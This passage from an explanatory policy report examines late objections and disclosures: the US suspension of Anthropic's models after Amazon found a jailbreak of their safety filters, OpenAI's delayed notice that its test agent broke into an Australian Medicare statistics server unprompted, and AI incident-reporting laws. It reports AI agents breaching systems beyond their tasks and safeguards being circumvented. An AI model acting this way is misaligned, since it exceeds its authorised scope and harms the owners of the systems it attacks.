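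Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. In July 2026, International Business Times still described this appeal as something he had promised to do. It reported that an appeal was under way in a separate case, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

An appeal would be difficult. The German broadcaster DW reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested this herself, because when Musk ran out of time is a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely disturb factual findings. The appellate specialist Raffi Melkonian told reporters that appeals against jury verdicts are very hard to win, particularly on a finding about the time limit that the trial judge has already reviewed. This jury was only advisory, however, and the law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law, in *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*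 (2026), that such a jury's verdict technically has no standing with a higher court. The appeal judges would therefore have to look at Gonzalez Rogers's own decision, which she gave within hours of the verdict.

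## The US order that suspended Anthropic's models three days after release

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, and most customers did not get them back until 1 July. Unlike SOMI and Musk, who lost because they had waited, the US government got the models disabled within hours. Whether it had waited at all depends on what officials knew before the release.

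Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same system with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic released it only to selected organisations that use it for defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the general public with extra filters, which pass requests about hacking and some other subjects to a weaker model. Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, or a way round some of those filters.

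### A phone call and a ninety-minute deadline

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order to a call on 11 June about another matter, in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, happened to mention the jailbreak to White House officials. Amazon had already told Anthropic about it. The officials referred Jassy to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The formal letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived just after 5 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

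Formally, Lutnick had demanded only that Anthropic obtain a licence before letting foreign nationals use the models. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the demand covered foreign users in California and Anthropic's own foreign staff. In effect, it was a request to suspend the models, backed by criminal penalties. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official as saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

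On 26 June the department let roughly 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

### What officials had seen by 9 June

Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes tests of Fable's safeguards by its own staff, outside firms and the UK's AI Security Institute. It mentions working with the US government on access to Mythos 5, but not on testing Fable. Three days later, the company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government had also helped to attack the safeguards in the weeks before launch. It put the testing at thousands of hours, but that total covers every tester, and nobody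 has published the American share. The two accounts are compatible, since a launch post need not list every tester, but Anthropic reported the US government's role in testing, which matters most here, only after the suspension gave it a reason to.

A third account, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The post gives no date for the test of the original safeguards, which could have taken place before the launch or during the talks in June.

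A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials of the planned release date several times and that they had not objected. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports a stronger claim from Anthropic, that it had the government's explicit approval to deploy Fable. None of the officials Axios quotes confirmed this. One complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and had released the model anyway. Anthropic did know this, and had said in its launch post that it was probably impossible to rule jailbreaks out, so any official who read the post on 9 June also knew.

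In a separate dispute around the start of June, officials had threatened export controls because a foreign telecommunications company they suspected of links to China had received access to Mythos. Anthropic withdrew the access. Herrera and Nolan also relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. A source familiar with Anthropic says nobody had warned the company that exporting Fable might be a threat. If both accounts are right, part of the government wanted a halt before the release but did not tell Anthropic. However, the Post's sources are anonymous, and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that the newspaper belongs to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman.

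The public record therefore does not show whether the halt request was late. Neither side has released the notices, the test results or the approval that Anthropic says it received. Outsiders may never see the test results, because administration officials reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

### Three objections with three dates

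Part of the difficulty is that officials objected to several things. Their complaint about Amazon's jailbreak was prompt, because Jassy told Bessent about it on 11 June and the order followed the next day. The US official who spoke to Axios said the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention, so it seems to have done at least some checking in between.

A broader objection was that Anthropic should not offer a model this capable if anyone could get round its safeguards. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that White House officials at first told WIRED they would allow a re-release only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could circumvent the safeguards on any of its most advanced models. Security experts doubted that any company could guarantee this. The broader objection did not depend on Amazon's discovery, so officials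 who knew the release date could have raised it before the release.

The objection to foreign access was older still, since Anthropic had been sharing an earlier Mythos model with selected organisations since April.

At the end of June the government accepted much less than a guarantee. Anthropic fixed the specific flaw and, 9to5Mac reports, agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on how to release future models. So the technical fix that ended the suspension addressed the officials' timely objection.

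### Who bears the cost of a halt after launch

A regulator with early access can object before any customer has the model. Two weeks after the Fable order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted US organisations, and OpenAI agreed. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Fable shutdown, and the White House had previewed the model's abilities. OpenAI had planned a wider launch and disliked the change. The limit denied its customers a model they had been expecting, but it did not take away a tool they were already using, as the Fable order did to some of Anthropic's customers.

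Customers probably depended on the suspended models more than three days of availability would suggest. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the order mattered especially to businesses whose systems adopt the newest model automatically. Such a business can come to rely on a model without anyone there deciding to. But Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, its next most capable, stayed available, so many customers could return to the tools they had used the week before. The case for objecting early would be much stronger if officials had stayed silent for six months.

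The opposite view is that some faults appear only after release, when many more people can try the system. Anthropic's testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. Amazon's researchers then found a narrower one within days. Unlike the Hamburg commissioner, who knew what Meta planned and dropped his procedure on the day training began, American officials may have had nothing so specific to act on until 11 June. A rule that let them object only before release would have kept them from acting on a fault found afterwards.

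Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, doubts that the main safety check should happen at launch. She told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that companies want to launch fast, so any test required beforehand is likely to be rushed. She suggests assessing each company's most capable internal models at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, because staff can misuse an unreleased model and adversaries can steal it. Under her proposal, it would matter less whether an objection came before or after launch.

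### Should silence bind a regulator?

If officials merely said nothing about Fable before 9 June, there is little reason to bar them from objecting later. The people a cyberattack would hurt were not responsible for that silence, and most had no say. A rule barring late objections would make them suffer for official slowness. It would also encourage regulators to object to every model as a precaution, and developers to give notice late and with as little detail as possible.

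Explicit approval would strengthen Anthropic's position. A company that launches because officials told it to go ahead, and is harmed as a result, has something like an estoppel argument, which depends on the company having been misled. But officials who honestly approved Fable on what they knew in early June would not have misled anyone about a flaw that Amazon had not yet found. They would be more to blame if they had approved it while the NSA was pressing for controls.

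Silence should also carry some weight. Anthropic says it told officials the release date and let them test the safeguards, but the order still suspended its model on a Friday night. Another developer might conclude that cooperating early doesn't help.

A reasonable compromise is to let a regulator's earlier silence affect how it carries out a halt, but not its power to order one. A regulator that had weeks with a model and raised no concern should at least give written reasons, allow some time to comply unless the danger is immediate, and keep the halt as narrow as it can. The Commerce Department's second letter shows that a narrower order was possible. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that this letter, of 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos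 5. If the first letter had included those exemptions, some defenders of critical systems might have kept the model throughout.

### What the critics complained about

Few of the public complaints concerned lateness. Far more concerned the missing explanation and the legal basis, and some were about haste.

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which carries Bloomberg's account of a copy of the letter, also reports that Lutnick cited export laws but gave no other basis for the restrictions. One of those laws covers technology that foreign military intelligence might use, and Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick did not explain which of those uses the models made possible.

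Anthropic knew more about the reasons for the order than its complaint suggests. In the same statement, it said that officials had given it verbal evidence of a jailbreak and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. It could already argue that the flaw was narrow and that other companies' models could do the same things. Customers knew much less. The White House adviser David Sacks gave a public reason in a post the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that the administration had "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused its request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

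Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the same jailbreak, which may have been a further reason for the order. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with it. If the suspicion did drive the order, the company spent the first days of the dispute arguing about the wrong thing. Withholding reasons can cause this practical problem even when the request is prompt.

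Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what legal authority he had and when access would return. Another House member, Democrat Lori Trahan, objected that the administration was deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Both complaints would have been just as strong if Lutnick had sent the same letter on 8 June.

Nearly 150 security specialists criticised the substance of the order in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that they feared the order would weaken American defences. They also argued that rival models could find the same kinds of flaws, so removing Anthropic's would achieve little.

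Legion LegalTech, a US legal technology firm with developers in Canada, sued in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, eleven days after the order. It asked the court to set the order aside and grant a preliminary injunction, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the government had exceeded its powers under three statutes. Legion also pointed to the 90-minute deadline, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Lateness is not among these grounds. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, which left little for an injunction to stop.

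An earlier order would have spared customers the interruption, and Legion might have had no reason to sue. But the legal doubts would have remained, because the department had never treated access to an AI model as an export.

### The voluntary review

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order that offered a way to raise objections earlier. It asks developers of the most advanced models to submit them for federal review up to 30 days before release, and directs security agencies to develop a classified process for assessing them. Lau and colleagues describe the 30 days as coming before a model goes to "trusted partners", while Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* describes them as coming before public release. If a model is released in stages, officials would see it considerably sooner under the first description.

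The review is voluntary. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says the administration briefly considered licensing the most powerful models before choosing the lighter approach. Officials nevertheless accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the order. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* links the accusation to Anthropic releasing Fable without waiting for a new cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the article says could have approved the release. But the White House announced the clearinghouse only on 14 July, five weeks after Fable's launch. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the clearinghouse is meant to help find and fix software flaws that AI models discover, which is a different task from approving the models. Even a 30-day review starting the day Trump signed the order would have run until 2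 July, the day after Fable came back.

A completed review would probably have found some faults earlier and left a record of who knew what. It would not have protected Anthropic from a later halt, because the Commerce Department relied on export law, which applies whether or not a developer has taken part in a voluntary review. Even when Lutnick lifted the controls after weeks of government testing, he wrote that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the takedown had shown the review to be "not voluntary at all". He has a point about the pressure on developers, who will now hesitate to skip the review even though they have no assurance that passing it will protect them later.

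Anthropic has since promised officials earlier access to its models and their safeguards, with its staff on hand during the tests. It also promised to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, though without the fixed deadlines that some laws set for reporting incidents. By the end of July the White House had shared draft standards for the review with the leading developers but had not published them, so customers still could not tell what passing the review would mean.

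## OpenAI's late notice of the Medicare portal breach, and the reporting deadlines for developers

At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September 2026, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, about a security flaw in one of the agency's websites. Almost twelve weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent, an AI model that can browse the web and run commands by itself, had found the flaw and used it to break in. The email was an unusual objection because the company raising it had also caused the problem.

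The dates are much clearer for the Medicare breach than for the dispute over Anthropic's models, where outsiders still cannot tell what officials knew before the release. They are clearer because Katy Gallagher, Australia's minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws a timeline from them.

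### Eighty-three days

In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website that researchers use for totals on health spending and drug subsidies. Although nobody had told it to break in, the agent worked out how to make the server run commands sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the site's internal files and settings and left a small test file on the server.

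| Date (2026, Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in, between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles | 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
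| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and senior cybersecurity officials learn of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | 97 |

Many reports date the break-in to 18 June, which is correct in California time, where it was still late morning that day. The date 18 July, which also circulates, comes from the original version of an Associated Press story, reproduced in KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) carries the same story with the date corrected to June.

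OpenAI therefore took 54 days to find the break-in and another 29 to report it. The split between the two is slightly uncertain, because the documents show only that the security team had written up the incident by 12 August. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report that relays Guardian Australia, places the 1 September meeting almost a month after OpenAI learned of the intrusion, which would put the discovery in early August. If so, slightly more of the delay came after OpenAI had found the break-in.

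### Slow to notice and slow to tell

The two delays should be judged differently. During the first 54 days, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the break-in. The company found it while reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A company that searches old records will find old incidents, and blaming it for their age gives it a reason to stop searching.

But OpenAI designed the test, ran the agent and held the logs. By the English test of what it should have known, some of the 54 days might count against it. How many would depend on how hard the break-in was to spot. A monitoring system ought to flag an agent writing a file to a foreign government's server, though this is harder to expect when the system has to cover billions of runs.

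The other 29 days are harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". This is a believable reason for waiting, and SOMI never gave the judges in Schleswig a reason for its own delay. Staff who find a strange entry in a test log need to establish whether the agent reached a real website or a simulated one, whose website it was, and what the agent took. They may also have had a queue of cases to sort through, since OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents.

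Even so, four weeks is a long time to spend on those questions. The most urgent was whether the flaw was still open, and OpenAI's staff would have had to break into the server again to check. Services Australia could test its own server, so OpenAI could have had the answer in August by asking. The agency's cybersecurity team began validating the report on Monday 14 September and confirmed the flaw the next day, with help from its penetration testers, who attack systems to find weaknesses.

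The delay also put Services Australia at risk, because it could not repair a flaw it did not know about. Anyone else who found the flaw during those 29 days could have used it too, though there is no sign that anyone did. Albanese said the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network, and Marles called the information the agent saw "not particularly sensitive".

### What Services Australia did with the email

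OpenAI emailed its warning to an address where the public can report security problems. Staff checked the inbox once a day and missed the email on the first day. They found it at 2.12 p.m. on Friday 11 September, about 36 hours after it arrived, and began to assess it straight away. The next recorded step came on Monday, when the security team started validating the flaw, warned other technology executives in the agency and began to tighten the site's defences. Analysts worked on it overnight. The government later closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems.

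Nobody involved appears to have discounted the warning because it was late. Services Australia tested the claim, found it true and fixed the problem. The delay was no reason to limit the remedy either, because nobody had come to rely on the hole in the statistics website by the time it was closed in September.

After OpenAI sent its email, word took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute. This was the slowest part of the official response, and OpenAI's lateness did not cause it, though the email's wording may have contributed. The email described a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified, which a busy reader could mistake for an ordinary bug report, missing that a foreign company's AI had broken into a government server.

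The government waited another five days before Albanese announced the breach to the public, and in the tabled messages, staff worried that OpenAI might announce it before the government was ready. The government had some reason to wait. According to Gallagher, it was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave it a technical briefing on 22 September. OpenAI gave much the same reason for its own silence, but it is more persuasive coming from the government, which had already started to repair the site.

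### Where the blame went

Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to give notice and that the way it did so was also unacceptable. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the break-in. He set up a taskforce to examine the incident, including whether anyone had committed a crime. Any charge would presumably concern the break-in, since the complaint about lateness was political.

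His complaint about the manner of the notice is partly fair. A public tip-off inbox is the normal place to report a flaw, and an independent security researcher would have used it. But OpenAI was responsible for the intrusion and had much better contacts. Altman met the deputy prime minister nine days before the email, and the breach did not come up. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then. If he did not, OpenAI had an internal reporting problem similar to the one at Services Australia.

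At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, largely accepted the criticism. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

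OpenAI was the only party that knew about the breach, and it could probably have stayed silent without consequences. It is reasonable to criticise OpenAI for the 29-day delay, but if developers who report late face a public rebuke and a criminal inquiry, the next one may choose not to report at all.

### How quickly developers disclosed other incidents

OpenAI disclosed its role faster in a case where the victim already knew of the attack. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. ITPro notes that OpenAI admitted its part before the end of the month, at most eleven days after finding out. Anthropic announced on 30 July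 that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April, so the public heard of the earliest incident about three months or more after it happened, although some of that time may have passed before Anthropic noticed. In the Medicare case OpenAI told the victim before the victim discovered the breach, but the public first heard of it from Albanese. These are too few cases to establish a pattern, but they fit the guess that developers disclose incidents faster when somebody else is about to do so.

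Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Sydney hearing that his company would notify Australian authorities of any such activity "within a matter of days, or sooner". This commitment is more specific than the promise of quick notice Anthropic gave American officials after the June suspension, but it is still voluntary. Both companies told the inquiry they would welcome a legal duty to report. The Australian government is considering one, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự*, a Vietnamese report, says ministers are also weighing criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent certain breaches.

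### The deadlines already in law

California, New York and the European Union have each adopted reporting deadlines for developers of the most capable models. These deadlines apply to companies, not to individual employees.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovering the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
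| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Determining, or reasonably believing, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | No fixed number: "without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
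| EU code of practice | Becoming aware that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | None of its own |

California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report each "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must report the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Fines apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and only the state attorney general can seek them.

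An analysis of the bill by the California State Assembly describes the limit as 15 days from the incident, but the enacted text counts from the day the developer discovers it. Under the analysis's version, a developer that took 54 days to notice an incident would have broken the law weeks before it knew there was anything to report. The enacted version avoids that absurd result, but it also lets a developer delay the deadline by not looking for incidents.

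SB 53 deals with slow detection through a separate requirement. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the developer does not follow it. A company that promised to review its agents' logs weekly and then didn't review them for two months could be in breach even if it reported the incident an hour after finding it. Separating the duty to monitor from the duty to report seems sensible, but the weakness of this approach is that each developer decides how much monitoring to promise.

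New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies the 72-hour reporting limit as a marked departure from California's 15 days. The two laws are otherwise similar. They share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. IRMI lists the contents of a New York report as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. California requires the same contents. Neither state lets private individuals sue over a missed report.

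New York's final law changed what starts the reporting deadline. When Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), described a deadline of 72 hours after a developer has determined that an incident occurred. A developer could delay its report without missing that deadline by taking longer to make the determination. Under the final law, as PolicyRisk summarises it, the 72 hours also start when the developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, which largely removes the advantage of investigating slowly.

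The European AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, calls for a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A developer that misses a deadline will have trouble arguing that it reported without undue delay, though it has not automatically broken the law. The Act's separate deadlines for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, will apply once the postponed rules for those systems take effect.

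Congress could still override the state deadlines. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also allows California's emergency office to accept a federal reporting rule instead if that rule is about as strict or stricter. A developer that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it also violates SB 53.

None of these rules bars a late report. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the reports developers submit, with no exception for those that arrive after day 15. The developer may have to pay a penalty, but the office must still review its report. Penalizing whoever gives a late warning about danger, while still considering the warning, is the right choice because a state that refused late reports would mostly harm itself.

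Under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, a company that discovers a leak of personal data normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, and if it takes longer, it must give its reasons along with the notice. The AI laws in California and New York could easily include the same requirement to explain a late notice. OpenAI would then have had to explain the 29-day delay in its email of 10 September, and Australian officials would not have needed to get the explanation from the company afterwards.

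### Was the Medicare breach reportable at all?

It is unclear whether these deadlines would have applied to the Medicare breach. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and the breach does not fit any of them well.

- **Tampering with or theft of the model's weights** (the numbers that make up a trained model), if it leads to death or injury. Nobody touched the weights.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight is one of the listed causes, and an unsupervised break-in looks very much like that. But the harm was nowhere near the threshold.
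- **Loss of control that causes death or injury.** OpenAI arguably lost control of the agent for an hour, but no one was hurt.
- **A model that deceives its own developer** to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agent got round the Australian government's controls. Nothing made public suggests that it deceived OpenAI.

The last category excludes tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI would not have needed that exclusion, which it could not have relied on anyway because this was a test of research skills.

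New York's law would probably lead to the same result, because the definition summarised in *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* has the same four categories. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the 2025 text also covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, and gave as an example a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request. An agent that breaks into a government server when asked to look up drug spending has surely done that. Lawyers could still have argued about whether a break-in at a statistics website suggested that the model could cause critical harm, but OpenAI would have had to take the question seriously. New York dropped this wording when it brought its law closer to California's.

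The closest applicable deadline is the EU code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which expressly include cyberattacks. It is debatable whether this breach was serious enough to qualify. It also took place in Australia and involved an internal model, while the AI Act covers models on the European market, so a European regulator would have had difficulty claiming jurisdiction.

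OpenAI's notice was therefore late by ordinary standards, and by the company's own later admission, but probably not under any of these laws, which were written for larger disasters. But small incidents give warning of large ones, and if a law requires reports only after injuries, regulators will learn of a model's dangerous tendency only after it has hurt someone.

Even if the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have reported it to an office in Sacramento or New York. California's emergency office may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the list does not include the owner of the breached server. The reports are also exempt from public records requests. These limits reflect the laws' purpose. Findings published by the New York State Senate describe reporting as a way for the government to monitor dangerous capabilities as they emerge,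 which is worthwhile but different from telling a victim to patch a website. A duty modelled on the Medicare case would also have to require notice to the victim.

### Twenty-nine days against each limit

The table below assumes for the sake of argument that the breach was reportable and that OpenAI learned of it on 12 August. It includes a seven-day limit as a middle option that a legislature might choose.

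| Limit | Due date, counted from 12 August | Days late on 10 September | Due date, counted from the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 15 August | 26 | 22 June |
| 5 days | 17 August | 24 | 24 June |
| 7 days | 19 August | 22 | 26 June |
| 15 days | 27 August | 14 | 4 July |

OpenAI missed every deadline by at least two weeks, so it would have been late whether developers had three days or fifteen. If the deadlines had been counted from the break-in, OpenAI could not have met any of them, because each due date in the last column falls more than a month before 12 August.

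The result changes if the clock starts when the developer finishes checking. Suppose OpenAI had completed its validation on 8 September and counted that as the date it determined that an incident had occurred. Its email on 10 September would then have met even the 72-hour limit. The same conduct could be prompt or 26 days late, depending on whether the statute includes the words "reasonably believing". A legislature with limited attention for this subject would do better to focus on what starts the clock than on the number of days.

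### Do short limits produce bad reports?

Developers have a reasonable objection to short deadlines. In the first three days after a discovery, a company may not know what its model did, and a hurried report may be thin or wrong. A false alarm wastes the recipient's time, and a falsely reassuring report is worse because the recipient may stop looking. The problem grows with the number of reports. If OpenAI had reported every odd line from billions of runs, the one email that mattered to Services Australia might have sat in that inbox for much longer than 36 hours.

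The Medicare case supports this objection less than one would expect. OpenAI spent at least 29 days checking before it sent its first notice, which was five paragraphs long and may still have contained a mistake. OpenAI said in the notice that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords and similar keys), but Báo Mới lists authentication information among the data the agent retrieved. That account is second-hand, and its author may have garbled a technical detail. If it is right, the long wait did not produce a reliable report, and Services Australia could have started looking in August for exposed passwords.

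A first notice does not have to be complete. SB 53 lets a developer file an amended report when it learns more. New York's new oversight office can require follow-ups after an incident. Signatories of the EU's code must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. These rules allow a developer to say on day three that an agent seems to have entered a server, that the flaw may still be open, and that details will follow, and Services Australia could have acted on that information.

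One remaining worry is that a company might be punished for an honest mistake in an early report. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. New York makes a similar allowance in one case. According to Hochul's memo, when an unconnected third party has modified a model, the developer's report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. It would make sense to allow this in all first reports.

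At the hearing, an MP asked Kwon whether OpenAI had used AI to write the email to Services Australia. He said he did not think so, but that the company would check. Days later, according to Antena 3, Guardian Australia reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the wording and formatting, and that people had checked the final text. Kwon's answer seems to have been wrong, but he had presented it as provisional, and the committee was probably no worse off than if he had refused to answer until he was certain.

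The trigger for reporting has to require more than bare suspicion, because supplements do not limit the number of reports. "Reasonably believing" is about the right standard. It would let a developer spend a day or two ruling out a simulated website or a logging error, but not a month investigating exactly which files the agent had read.

### Making a late report better than none

A fine for late reporting works only if reporting late still costs a company less than staying silent. The text of SB 53 does not guarantee this, because it covers late and missing reports with the same phrase, failing "to report an incident as required", and sets the same $1 million maximum for both. The court must base the amount on the severity of the violation, so it could fine a company that reported on day 29 less than one that never reported. But lawyers advising a company on day 16 would not know how lenient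 a court might be.

The fines are also small compared with the cost of finding incidents. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to search its records for incidents like this one, so two days of searching cost as much as the largest fine for failing to report what it finds. A developer that cared only about money would save far more by cancelling the search than by ignoring the deadline.

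A legislature could make the penalties clearer by setting a low fine for a late report that the developer volunteers, increasing it with each week of unexplained delay, and setting a much higher fine for an incident that somebody else uncovers. OpenAI would then have been fined for its 29-day delay, but would still have had good reason to send the email after it.

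## How the US securities regulator cuts awards to insiders who report late

California's SB 53 sets the same maximum fine for a late report as for no report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) instead reduces the award for insiders who report a fraud late, so they can still expect more money than if they had stayed silent. Congress created the award programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. People who voluntarily give the SEC original information receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected if the information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. According to the SEC (2015), the awards come from a fund financed by lawbreakers' sanctions and take nothing from harmed investors. In fiscal year 2025 the agency awarded over $60 million in 31 cases, according to a commentary by the law firm Phillips & Cohen, *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY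 2025*.

The programme sets no deadline for tips, but a late tip must still contribute to the case. The SEC (2026) paid nothing for one that arrived about 30 months after the agency had publicly posted the case, because by then it could not have affected the outcome. Award claims do have a strict deadline of 90 days after the SEC posts notice of a successful case, which the agency enforced in an *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2014). A whistleblower who misses this deadline loses the award, but the case against the wrongdoer is unaffected.

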